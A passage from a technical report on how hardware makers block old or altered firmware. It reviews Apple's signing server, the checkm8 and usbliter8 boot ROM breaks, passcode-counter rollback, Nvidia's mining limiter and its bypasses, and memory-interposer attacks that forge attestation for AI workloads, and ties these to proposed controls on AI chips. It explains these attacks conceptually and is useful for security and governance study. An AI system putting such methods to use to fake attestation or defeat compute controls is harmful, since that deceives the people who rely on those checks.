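The fingerprints stop an owner from altering the release, the chip number stops them from using another phone's approval, and the one-time number stops them from reusing an old approval.

Apple retires a version by taking it off the list. After that, nobody can get a new approval for it, even though the files are still online and Apple's original signature on them is still valid. This burns no fuses, so Apple can't run out of them, and it can correct a mistake by putting the version back on the list.

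The signing server also has drawbacks. A device with an Apple-designed chip must be online to update, and Apple has to run the server for as long as people use the devices. Apple must also keep a signing key behind a system that answers public requests all day. The IETF warned that an attacker might get code signed under this arrangement without stealing the key. AI chips would depend on the proposed licence servers in a similar way.

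When Apple stops signing a version, phones that already run it are also unaffected. Their stored approvals don't expire, so they keep starting the old software until the owner updates or has to reinstall. Apple's server controls installation, whereas a boot ROM or bootloader that checks a fuse counter can reject old firmware every time the device starts.

Apple now allows a small rollback. Since iOS 26.1, it can send out small patches, called Background Security Improvements, for parts such as the Safari browser. An owner can remove them and return to the last full update, which also brings back the flaws they fixed. Apple says it allows this because a patch may break something. The same worry makes other companies slow to raise a version counter. Apple limits the security risk by letting owners remove only these small patches.

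### Saved approvals

The first version of the scheme, introduced with the iPhone 3GS in 2009, had no one-time number, so every request for a given phone and version was the same, and so was every valid answer. An attacker could therefore store a copy of Apple's approval and present it again later, which saurik called a "beginner's attack" in *Caching Apple's Signature Server* (September 2009).

Users had to act while Apple was still approving the version they wanted. Before Apple stopped approving iPhone OS 3.0 that month, Cydia had collected approvals for more than 50,000 phones. A server that imitated Apple's then supplied the saved approval whenever an owner wanted to reinstall 3.0. Apple had raised the minimum version it would approve, but the phones kept no record of that minimum, so they accepted a genuine approval from the week before just as they would a new one.

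Jailbreakers wanted old versions because they contained useful flaws, and app developers wanted them for testing. saurik urged other people to save approvals too, in case an update broke something their business depended on, such as an email account or a to-do list. The collection eventually covered tens of millions of phones. Apple could easily spot and block that many requests from a handful of machines, so Cydia began collecting each phone's approvals from the phone itself.

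Apple's answer was the one-time number, which appeared in test versions of iOS 5 in June 2011. The Next Web's *Apple “steps up its game”, new iOS 5 firmware to block downgrades* (2011) reported the change after a group of iPhone hackers noticed it. An approval now had to contain a number that the phone had only just generated. If the number is 64 bits long, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, so even someone who had saved a million approvals for one phone would have one chance in

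1.8 × 10¹⁹ / 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹³

or one in 18 trillion, of holding the right one. Apple's *iOS Security* (2012) says that the number is there to stop an attacker from saving the server's response and using it for a later downgrade. Simple replay had worked for about two years by the time iOS 5 reached the public in October 2011.

The fix had gaps at first. Apple could not replace the earliest start-up code in phones it had already sold, and that code still accepted the old kind of approval. The new scheme also had mistakes. The calculation above assumes a fresh number each time, but in some circumstances the phone kept the same one, so a saved approval worked again. By October 2012 a public tool used a gap of this kind to move certain phones and tablets between versions of iOS 5. iPad 2 owners with saved approvals for iOS 4 and iOS 5 could also go from iOS 6 back to iOS 4, which predated the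 one-time number, and then up to iOS 5.

By early 2013, saved approvals had few uses left. saurik had to tell Cydia's users that every iOS 6 approval it had requested for them was useless because the requests had left out some of the files, an error nobody had noticed for months. Such approvals would still have helped on only three models, the iPhone 3GS, the iPhone 4 and one iPod touch, and hackers could already get past the start-up checks on those through a boot ROM flaw published in 2010.

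Someone who already controls a phone's operating system may still be able to replay a saved approval by making the phone reuse the one-time number it was issued for. Xbox 360 owners faced the same circular problem in 2007, when they needed a vulnerable version in order to return to one. Even when the number matches, some downgrades fail because the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, needs compatible software of its own.

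### checkm8 and usbliter8

Apple keeps the list of permitted versions on its server, where the phone's owner can't change it, but the phone still has to check the approval. An attacker who controls the boot ROM can skip that check, so Apple's refusal to approve an old release has no effect.

On 27 September 2019 a researcher called axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on a memory-handling mistake in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which are used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Trend Micro's *Permanent Jailbreak on iPhones Possible Using Checkm8 Unpatchable Exploit* noted that researchers and hobbyists had not had access at this level for almost a decade. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, found no practical remedy except replacing the device.

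The attack requires a cable and physical possession of the phone, and its effect disappears at the next restart. In *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*, Schneier reports axi0mX's view that criminals could use it to install malware only in very limited circumstances. But an owner who wants to run old or altered software on their own phone can easily meet both requirements.

Paradigm Shift, a European security research firm, published the second break, usbliter8, on 18 June 2026. It affects the next two chip generations, the A12 and A13. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* reports that the bug seems to be in the circuitry that handles USB rather than in Apple's code. The A11 has software that happens to prevent the problem, and the A14 and later chips correctly set up a memory protection that the A12 and A13 did not. The A13 was much harder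 to break than the A12 because Apple had added a defence that detects some kinds of memory tampering. Paradigm Shift told Apple before publishing, and released working code.

| Chip | First product on sale | Public break | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 11 March 2011 | checkm8, 27 September 2019 | 8 years 6 months |
| A6 | 21 September 2012 | checkm8 | 7 years |
| A7 | 20 September 2013 | checkm8 | 6 years |
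| A8 | 19 September 2014 | checkm8 | 5 years |
| A9 | 25 September 2015 | checkm8 | 4 years |
| A10 | 16 September 2016 | checkm8 | 3 years |
| A11 | 22 September 2017 | checkm8 | 2 years |
| A12 | 21 September 2018 | usbliter8, 18 June 2026 | 7 years 9 months |
| A13 | 20 September 2019 | usbliter8 | 6 years 9 months |
| A14 | 23 October 2020 | none known | more than 6 years |

The first seven rows record a single test of Apple's security, because one flaw exposed all seven generations on the same day. The elapsed times fall by about a year per row only because Apple launches a new chip about once a year, and their average, 5.1 years, mostly reflects that schedule.

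Counting by flaw leaves two observations, 8½ years for checkm8 and 7¾ years for usbliter8, each measured from the first chip affected. These figures measure how long the flaws went without public discovery, which can be much longer than a particular buyer was protected. Someone who bought an iPhone 8 when it came out had only two years, because Apple had reused code that people had been able to study since 2011.

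Apple's reuse of chip designs also spread the flaws to other kinds of product. The T2, a security chip in Intel-based Macs, is based on the A10 and so was vulnerable to checkm8, as MacRumors' *Apple's T2 Chip Has Unpatchable Security Flaw, Claims Researcher* (2020) reported. Apple put the A13 into a new iPad in September 2021 and a desktop monitor in March 2022, when the A14 was already on sale. Buyers of that monitor had a little over four years before the public break, compared with the 6 years 9 months in the table.

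When each attack became public, Apple was already selling chips without the flaw. The A12 had been out for a year when checkm8 appeared, and the A14 for more than five and a half years when usbliter8 did. In a statement added to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*, Apple said it had fixed the later vulnerability in newer devices years before the research. If Apple's engineers fixed it knowingly, rather than removing it by accident in a redesign, then Apple knew about the flaw by 2020.

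### The Secure Enclave

Neither attack directly revealed the secrets in the Secure Enclave, a small processor on the same chip as the main one but with its own boot ROM, operating system and protected memory. Every iPhone since the 5s (2013) has one. It processes fingerprint and face data and protects the encryption keys for the owner's files.

Those keys depend on both the passcode and a secret number that Apple's factory burns into each chip. Software can ask the chip to compute with the secret number but cannot read it, so a thief can't copy the encrypted files onto a faster computer and guess the passcode there. The guessing has to happen on the phone. Apple made each guess take about 80 milliseconds in 2012. At that speed, trying every passcode would take

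10,000 × 0.08 s = 800 s, or about 13 minutes, for four digits

1,000,000 × 0.08 s = 80,000 s, or about 22 hours, for six digits

The slow calculation alone does not protect a short passcode. The phone also has to count wrong guesses, impose longer and longer waits, and erase the keys after ten failures if the owner has turned that setting on. An attacker who can turn the count back avoids both the waits and the erasure. Like a version counter, a passcode counter therefore has to be protected against rollback, although it resets after a correct guess.

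Hatleback and colleagues say that without the passcode or fingerprint, someone using checkm8 still can't reach data that the Secure Enclave protects. This doesn't apply to the iPhone 4S, 5 and 5c, which have A5 or A6 chips and no Secure Enclave.

Trail of Bits, an American security firm, points out in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) that Apple's threat model for the Secure Enclave included another exploit of the main boot ROM. If somebody lowers the phone's security level, for example, the Secure Enclave changes the secret it combines with the passcode, and the owner's files can no longer be decrypted. With the A13 chip, Apple added a circuit designed to protect some keys even if the Secure Enclave's own boot ROM has a flaw.

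The Secure Enclave can still be attacked despite this separation. According to SecurityWeek, Paradigm Shift said usbliter8 leaves it intact but opens "wider attack vectors" against it. In July 2020 Pangu, a Chinese hacking team, announced a flaw in the Secure Enclave's boot ROM on some older chips. Researchers working on the T2 combined this flaw with checkm8 and claimed that an attacker could then get around a Mac's disk encryption. A boot ROM break can therefore be the first of several steps, though the later steps may take years or never happen.

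### The iPhone 5c's passcode counter

In December 2015 the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c, the work phone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not get past the passcode and asked the National Security Agency, which could not either. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write a special version of iOS without the limits on passcode guesses. Apple refused. In March the government postponed the hearing less than a day before it was due, and later that month it dropped its demand because it had got into the phone another way.

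Outside experts had suggested that the FBI could copy the phone's memory chip, try some passcodes, and restore the chip's old contents. The 5c kept its count of wrong guesses in that chip, outside the main processor, so this would also restore the old count. On 24 March the FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters that the method "doesn't work."

Six months later, *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that NAND mirroring does work. Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, bought used phones on eBay and spent less than $100 on parts from ordinary electronics distributors, not counting laboratory instruments or his own time. The paper describes several setbacks, including corrupted memory and an undocumented way of storing data that made the first copies useless.

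The first working version restored the phone's original memory chip after every six guesses. Trying all four-digit passcodes would take at most

10,000 / 6 ≈ 1,667

restorations, or less than two days. A six-digit passcode could need more than 160,000, and a chip of this type survives only a few thousand. Skorobogatov then learned to make working copies of the chip, which spared the original and cut the maximum to about 20 hours for four digits and about three months for six.

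This is a rollback attack on data rather than firmware. The phone ran Apple's software unmodified and the memory chip returned its contents accurately, but the phone had no way to check whether those contents were old. A minimum firmware version stored in ordinary memory has the same weakness. Skorobogatov thought most of Apple's obstacles to the attack relied on obscurity.

A university researcher with a small budget carried out an attack that Comey, then the FBI director, had publicly ruled out. An official denial is therefore weak evidence that an attack is impossible. Nobody outside the bureau knows whether the FBI had tried the method properly before Comey made his statement.

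### Dedicated storage for counters

On phones with a Secure Enclave, Apple moved the anti-replay records to a separate memory chip that only the Secure Enclave can reach. In the A8 to A11 generations, this chip was ordinary rewritable memory with no security features of its own. Apple acknowledges that only the chip's physical connection reserved it for the Secure Enclave.

From the A12 onwards, Apple replaced it with the Secure Storage Component, a small security chip with its own permanent code and secret key, and sensors for physical tampering. The chip and the Secure Enclave communicate over an encrypted link and can verify each other, so an attacker can't simply substitute a copy, as Skorobogatov did with the 5c's memory.

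Devices that Apple first released in autumn 2020 or later have a second-generation component that counts the guesses itself. Its "counter lockboxes" each hold a count, a maximum, data for checking the passcode and a random value that helps produce the secret needed to unlock the owner's files. When somebody enters a passcode, the component first adds one to the count. If the new count is over the maximum, it erases the lockbox. Otherwise it checks the passcode and, if it is correct, releases the secret and resets the count to zero.

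The chip counts each guess before checking it because an attacker could otherwise cut the power after learning that a guess was wrong but before the chip recorded it. With at most ten guesses, an attacker has a 0.001% chance (10 in 1,000,000) of finding a randomly chosen six-digit passcode. Restoring the phone's main memory no longer helps, because the count is stored elsewhere. After too many guesses the chip also erases the secret, so even a perfect earlier copy of the encrypted files is unreadable.

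No method of rolling back these counters is publicly known after about six years, so they are a censored case. Police forces and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to attack the iPhone, but buyers of such an attack would want to keep it secret. The lack of a published attack is therefore weaker evidence of security here than it is for a games console, where hackers gain prestige by publishing.

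### Phone unlocking as a business

The San Bernardino phone, an iPhone 5c, is the best-documented case of a private break before a public one. The government said it had accessed the phone's data by 28 March 2016, and Skorobogatov gave the first public demonstration of a hardware attack on the 5c's passcode limit almost six months later, in September. The FBI had used a different method, so the gap does not measure how long one method stayed secret. It emerged in 2021 that Azimuth Security, a small Australian company, had opened the phone with a chain of software flaws. The FBI reportedly paid about $900,000, while Skorobogatov spent about $100 on parts.

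The FBI's situation helps explain the price: it needed access to one particular phone within weeks, without damaging it, when no public method existed. Skorobogatov, by contrast, could ruin test phones and take as long as he needed.

Other companies sell unlocking as a regular product. By early 2018 the American firm Grayshift was offering police a device called GrayKey, which guessed the passcodes of locked iPhones. It cost $15,000 for a limited number of uses or $30,000 for unlimited use, and Grayshift did not reveal which flaws the device exploited. That July, Apple began blocking new data connections to a phone that had been locked for more than an hour. Apple still has a version of this rule, which helps against attacks that need a data connection to the running phone, even when Apple does not know how they work.

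The evidence for the boot ROM is thinner, and nobody has documented a secret use of either checkm8 or usbliter8 before its publication. Trail of Bits wrote that it would not be surprising if Cellebrite, an Israeli company that extracts data from phones for police, had used checkm8 before 2019, but this was a guess. SecurityWeek said only that usbliter8 could be very useful to such companies. The CIA reportedly studied ways into Apple's chips years before checkm8.

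Companies that unlock iPhones have reason to keep their methods secret. If Apple learns how a method works, the company loses its product and its customers lose access to phones they want to search. The table's dates for checkm8 and usbliter8 are therefore looser upper bounds on when the first secret break happened than most of the console dates.

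## Graphics and server chips: Nvidia's mining limiter and attacks on protected computing

Consoles and phones restrict which programs their owners can run. In February 2021, Nvidia tried to restrict a single kind of calculation on graphics cards that could otherwise run any program. This is closer to what rules on AI chips would have to do, and many of the cards' owners had a financial reason to resist.

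The calculation was mining for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that at the time rewarded computers for solving puzzles by trial and error. Graphics cards are good at this, and miners were buying so many that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its hash rate, the number of attempts per second, by about half. Miners could buy a separate line of cards without display outputs. The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February.

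Nvidia put the limiter in the driver, the program that lets a computer's operating system control the card. The driver runs on the computer, so it isn't firmware, but Nvidia signs it and the card checks it in much the same way. According to TechSpot, Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo wrote on 19 February that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. Nvidia had also said that an older driver would not restore full speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*. That was true when the card went on sale, because every driver that supported it contained the limiter.

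### A genuine driver without the limit

On 16 March, nineteen days after the launch, Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that Nvidia had mistakenly removed much of the limit. The change was in driver 470.05, which Nvidia had released to developers and people who test early versions of Windows. Nvidia said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies were already circulating. The driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected miners to be able to use it indefinitely.

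The card accepted driver 470.05 because its signature was genuine, so nobody had to steal a key, forge a version number or glitch a chip. It kept accepting the driver even after Nvidia no longer wanted it to. Anti-rollback is meant for this situation, but the fourth condition failed because Nvidia had no way to raise the minimum version on cards in other people's computers. Apple could have dealt with the same mistake by removing the release from its server's list, but a graphics card doesn't check with a server before accepting a driver.

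The driver did less damage than it might have because it worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of Nvidia's other checks for mining machines still worked. Smith estimated that a card without the limiter could earn about $5 a day.

### Why only new cards got the repair

On 29 April Nvidia released driver 466.27 and announced that RTX 3060 cards shipping from mid-May would require that version or a newer one. Driver 466.27 was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number, because Nvidia develops several series in parallel. A card that compared public version numbers would therefore have accepted 470.05. The revised cards must have used some other record of which driver was newer, like the separate security counter that Ban recommends.

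Nvidia did not explain how the new cards did this. Smith (2021) guessed in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that the company had blown an eFuse or two in each new chip so that it would reject older card firmware. The newer firmware would then reject older drivers, and the newer drivers would enforce the limit. TechSpot relayed a report that Nvidia was replacing the chip with a virtually identical new revision. Both accounts may describe the same change, if the revision was the old design with different fuses blown.

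Either way, Nvidia had to make the repair in the factory. It could have written new firmware for cards already sold, but owners would have had to install it, and miners who did would have lost about half of each card's income. A new driver wouldn't have helped either, because miners could keep the old one. Cards from the first two and a half months of sales could keep using driver 470.05 for as long as they worked. Nvidia sold the original and repaired cards under the same name, so buyers couldn't tell which they were getting.

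From late May Nvidia also limited mining on newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change would not affect cards people had already bought. These models first went on sale in 2020 without a limit, so the new units had to reject the old drivers from the start.

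### Miners get past the detector

The next defeats worked without old drivers. On 15 August 2021, NBMiner's developers released a version of the mining program that recovered up to 70% of an LHR card's full mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* reported that this version worked with Nvidia's latest drivers on both Windows and Linux.

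On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced a full bypass of the limiter, in a message that The Cryptonomist reproduced. Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the card's hash rate rose from 77 million attempts a second to between 108 and 110 million (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*). Two newer cards with a third version of the limiter remained restricted for another twelve days, until NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

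| Limiter | On sale from | Next public defeat | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RTX 3060 | 25 February 2021 | by 16 March 2021, Nvidia's own driver | 19 days |
| Revised RTX 3060 and LHR cards | mid to late May 2021 | 15 August 2021, partial | about 3 months |
| The same cards | mid to late May 2021 | 7 May 2022, full | almost 1 year |
| Third version | January 2022 | 19 May 2022, 90% of full speed | about 4 months |

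Nvidia's new minimum version seems to have worked, since miners turned to other methods on the revised cards. The failure was in how the limiter recognised mining and slowed it down. The card had to allow every other calculation, so miners could keep changing their software until the limiter no longer slowed it. Even a perfect version counter would not have prevented this. Nvidia could have improved the detector in a later driver, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that miners could stay on the current one.

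By the time of the full bypass, the limit hardly mattered. An RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and would have taken nearly a year to earn back its price, and Ethereum was preparing to abolish mining, which it did in September 2022. In October Nvidia released a driver without the limiter and left the change out of the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). TechPowerUp interpreted the removal as an attempt to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer wrote in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* that this made little sense, because mining was no longer profitable with or without the limiter.

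### The Lapsus$ theft

Intruders broke into Nvidia's own systems between the partial and the full bypass. Reuters (2022) reported that the company discovered the breach on 23 February 2022 and confirmed on 1 March that the intruders had leaked employees' passwords and proprietary data. A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had taken a terabyte of data, including chip schematics, firmware and "everything about Falcon", a small controller inside Nvidia's graphics chips that handles security among other tasks.

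The group demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter and threatened to publish more files if it refused. It also offered to sell a way around the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* doubted this offer, since a group with a working bypass would not need Nvidia to remove the limiter. NiceHash had a bypass ten weeks later, but the press reports on it do not trace it to the stolen files.

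The leak included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. According to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, the certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers. The expiry dates therefore didn't block the old certificates, just as a version counter doesn't block old firmware if the maker never raises it. The certificates identify Nvidia to Windows and are separate from the keys that the graphics chips use to check firmware. There is no public report that the thieves obtained a firmware signing key.

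The attackers were not especially sophisticated. *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a report by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, examined the group and others like it and found no link to a state. Several members were juveniles. They bought stolen passwords, tricked help desks, paid employees for access, and exploited software flaws that vendors had already patched. The Board asked how companies that had failed to stop such a group could expect to stop a government.

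### Confidential computing and attestation

A company that rents a cloud server normally has to trust the provider, whose staff control the operating system and have physical access to the machine. Confidential computing is meant to remove that need. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory and blocks the provider's software from accessing it. Intel sells two versions, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's version is SEV-SNP. Nvidia brought the idea to AI chips with the H100, which *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes as the company's flagship.

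The customer can't see the machine, so everything depends on attestation, a signed statement by the chip about the firmware and programs it is running. The chip signs the statement with a secret attestation key:

report = chip's signature on (firmware version, fingerprint of the program, one-time number)

A customer who knows that version 7 has a flaw can refuse to send data to any machine that reports a version below 8. This is a form of anti-rollback in which the version check runs on the customer's computer, where the machine's owner can't interfere with it. The check fails if the owner obtains the attestation key, because the owner can then sign a report containing any version number.

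### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that extracted secrets from such machines. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. The interposers cost $1,000 or less, while earlier academic work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at around $170,000.

| Attack | Protection defeated | Type of memory | Equipment cost | What the attacker gains |
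|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | under €50 | access to protected memory and the ability to alter it |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | up to $1,000 | attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | under $1,000 | attestation keys, including ones that undermine Nvidia's GPU protection |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that used an interposer to redirect the processor's requests to other parts of memory. This allowed "corruption or replay of encrypted memory", they told the security news site The Hacker News (2025). Skorobogatov had used replay to reset the iPhone 5c's count of failed passcode attempts.

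In late 2024, the same group had published an attack called BadRAM, which used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, which lasted less than a year. The new interposer got past them by behaving normally until the researchers switched it over.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, eavesdropped on memory traffic without altering it. Memory encryption in these processors is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled value. If a program writes "yes", then "no", then "yes" again to the same place, an eavesdropper sees the first scrambled value return. Intel (2025) explains that the researchers built a dictionary from such repetitions and used it to translate scrambled values back into data. The data included attestation keys, which would let an attacker "masquerade as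 genuine SGX hardware", according to the researchers' statement in The Hacker News.

Both attacks applied to servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. On 28 October the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which extended the method to DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Intel launched the oldest of these in January 2023, two years and nine months before the attack became public. The researchers also took keys from AMD machines that used Ciphertext Hiding, a feature AMD had added to counter earlier attacks of this type.

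They then used the stolen keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips. The keys came from the server's main processor, but the two chips' protections work together, so a forged statement from the processor was enough to undermine both. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could run AI workloads with no protection while appearing to have it.

The team told Intel about the attack in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. So at least one group could carry it out six months before the public knew about it.

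A stolen attestation key does less damage than a stolen signing key such as the PlayStation 3's, because a thief can't use it to make a chip accept altered firmware. Each processor also has its own attestation key, so the vendor can stop trusting one key without affecting other processors. But until the vendor identifies the stolen key, the thief can use it to sign false attestations for any number of machines.

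TEE.fail also requires the attacker to control the operating system's kernel, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. This is a serious obstacle for an outside intruder, but a server's owner already has that control, and the owner is the attacker that governance proposals relying on attestation face.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results but replied that they had never promised to stop an attacker with physical access. Intel said its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against such an attacker, and it did not plan to list the flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which seems to be its answer to Battering RAM, takes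 the same position. Nvidia was reportedly preparing a statement when TEE.fail came out.

The vendors are right about what their technical papers promised, and they had a practical reason to promise no more. To detect replay, a processor needs a record of how recent each piece of memory is, which amounts to a version counter for every piece. With one 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block, the counters would take up

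8 / 64 = 1/8

as much space as the data, and the processor would have to protect and check them every time it used the memory. Intel's first version of SGX did keep such counters, but only for a small region of memory, up to 128 megabytes. Servers need to protect thousands of times as much.

Customers could still reasonably expect protection from physical attacks, because vendors and cloud companies promote confidential computing as protection from the provider, which has the server in its building. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the technology promised to protect workloads "even from the underlying infrastructure" but that its threat models had always excluded physical attacks.

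Intel advises customers to check the physical security of the machines they rely on. It says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. This is useful when the owner is a large cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose, but not when a customer or regulator suspects the owner. Intel also points to an integrity mode in its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which gives additional protection against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM.

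AMD has not applied its rule strictly. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and could let somebody run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model, but firmware updates could reduce the risk, and the company issued fixes from 2 December 2025. When a flaw requires only administrator rights, AMD treats it as an ordinary vulnerability. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists a CVE number and a schedule of fixes for one such flaw, which affects some products based on Zen 5, AMD's 2024 processor design.

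### AMD's microcode signatures

Google researchers found a flaw in a more basic AMD protection in February 2025. Microcode is the lowest level of a processor's own instructions. AMD can correct it with updates, and the processor is supposed to load only those that AMD has signed. But AMD used an unsuitable method to compute the fingerprint that the signature covers, so an attacker could write microcode with the same fingerprint as a genuine release and reuse that release's signature. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, allowed malicious microcode to run under SEV-SNP, as the blog Unmitigated Risk records. The attacker needed administrator rights but no interposer.

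AMD's signing key stayed secret, as Nintendo's did when hackers broke the Switch. The third condition failed because the code that checked signatures was flawed. AMD fixed the code with updates and changed its attestation reports so customers could verify that a machine had the fix. TEE.fail later showed that someone with an interposer could forge such reports.

### What vendors document about rollback

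Vendors of data-centre chips publish some details of how they block old firmware. An NVIDIA white paper on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, and the later Blackwell generation covers secure boot and the chain of trust that shows the hardware is genuine. NVIDIA's release notes for confidential computing list the oldest firmware that each feature accepts. One mode on the H100 and H200 requires Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later, and there are separate minimums for the H20 and H800, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. These minimums are requirements for using a feature, so they are less strict than an anti-rollback counter, which stops older firmware from starting at all.

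Nvidia also supplies software that customers can use to check a chip's attestation. The software compares the chip's signed measurements with reference values Nvidia publishes for each firmware version. The customer can then decide which versions to accept.

AMD's documentation for SEV-SNP describes two further measures. An operator can install new firmware provisionally and return to the previous version if something goes wrong. Once the operator commits to the new version, the chip refuses anything older. Ban and Espressif recommend the same order for smaller devices. The processor also computes the attestation key from a permanent secret and the firmware's security version numbers, so firmware at version 7 does not receive the key that would let it sign as version 8. Microsoft used a similar idea for game and system keys on the Xbox One.

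The design with the most complete public description is Caliptra, an open root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022. CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project, publishes the specifications, circuit design and boot ROM. Caliptra is a small block that a company builds into its own processor or AI chip. It starts from its own boot ROM, verifies its firmware, records fingerprints of the software that the rest of the chip loads, and signs the attestation.

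Each Caliptra firmware release includes a security version number signed by the maker, which the boot ROM compares with a minimum stored in fuses. The chip's owner can add a second signature, so that the chip runs only releases approved by both maker and owner. Caliptra's attestation certificates include both the version of the running firmware and the minimum recorded in the fuses. A remote party can therefore check whether a chip that has installed a fix can still go back to the previous release.

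## How long the protections lasted and how they failed

The shortest-lived of these protections held for nineteen days, and the longest has held for more than seventeen years. The table compares them, with ages as of 5 December 2026. Chips exposed by the same flaw share a row and are timed from the oldest. "Secure boot" covers attacks that let an owner run unapproved code at start-up or in the most privileged software. "Version check" covers attacks that only let an owner use genuine software the maker had retired.

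| Product | Protection | Launch | First public break | Years | What broke | Repair of units already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky 09 | pay-TV card | May 1994 | by mid-1995 | about 1.1 | card cloned | card replaced |
| DirecTV F | pay-TV card | June 1994 | by June 1996 | up to 2.0 | card counterfeited | card replaced |
| DirecTV H | pay-TV card | late 1996 | about early 1997 | about 0.3 | card memory altered | card replaced |
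| DirecTV HU | pay-TV card | early 1999 | January 2001 | about 2.0 | card altered | card replaced |
| DirecTV fourth card | pay-TV card | April 2002 | none known by 2008 | more than 6 | – | – |
| Xbox 360 | secure boot | November 2005 | December 2006 | 1.1 | mistake in hypervisor | yes, by update |
| PlayStation 3 | secure boot | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4.1 | signing key | partly |
| iPhone, A5 to A11 | secure boot | March 2011 | September 2019 | 8.5 | mistake in boot ROM | no |
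| Xbox One, original | secure boot | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12.3 | fault injection | no |
| PlayStation 4 | secure boot | November 2013 | none known | more than 13.0 | – | – |
| Xbox One S and later | secure boot | August 2016 | none known | more than 10.3 | – | – |
| Switch, original | secure boot | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1.1 | mistake in boot ROM | no |
| Switch, corrected | secure boot | mid-2018 | mid-2020 | about 2.0 | fault injection | no |
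| iPhone, A12 and A13 | secure boot | September 2018 | June 2026 | 7.7 | flaw in USB circuitry | no |
| iPhone, A14 and later | secure boot | October 2020 | none known | more than 6.1 | – | – |
| PlayStation 5 | secure boot | November 2020 | none known | more than 6.1 | – | – |
| RP2350 microcontroller | secure boot | August 2024 | by January 2025 | 0.4 | fault injection | partly |
| Switch 2 | secure boot | June 2025 | none known | more than 1.5 | – | – |
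| Xbox 360 system software | version check | November 2005 | August 2007 | 1.8 | forged version number | yes, after two years |
| iPhone approvals | version check | June 2009 | September 2009 | 0.2 | old approvals reused | mostly |
| Xbox 360 bootloader | version check | August 2009 (first raised) | none known | more than 17.3 | – | – |
| PlayStation 5 | version check | November 2020 | none known | more than 6.1 | – | – |
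| RTX 3060 | version check | February 2021 | March 2021 | 0.05 | genuine driver without the limit | no |
| RTX 3060, revised | version check | May 2021 | none before Nvidia dropped the limiter | more than 1.4 | – | – |
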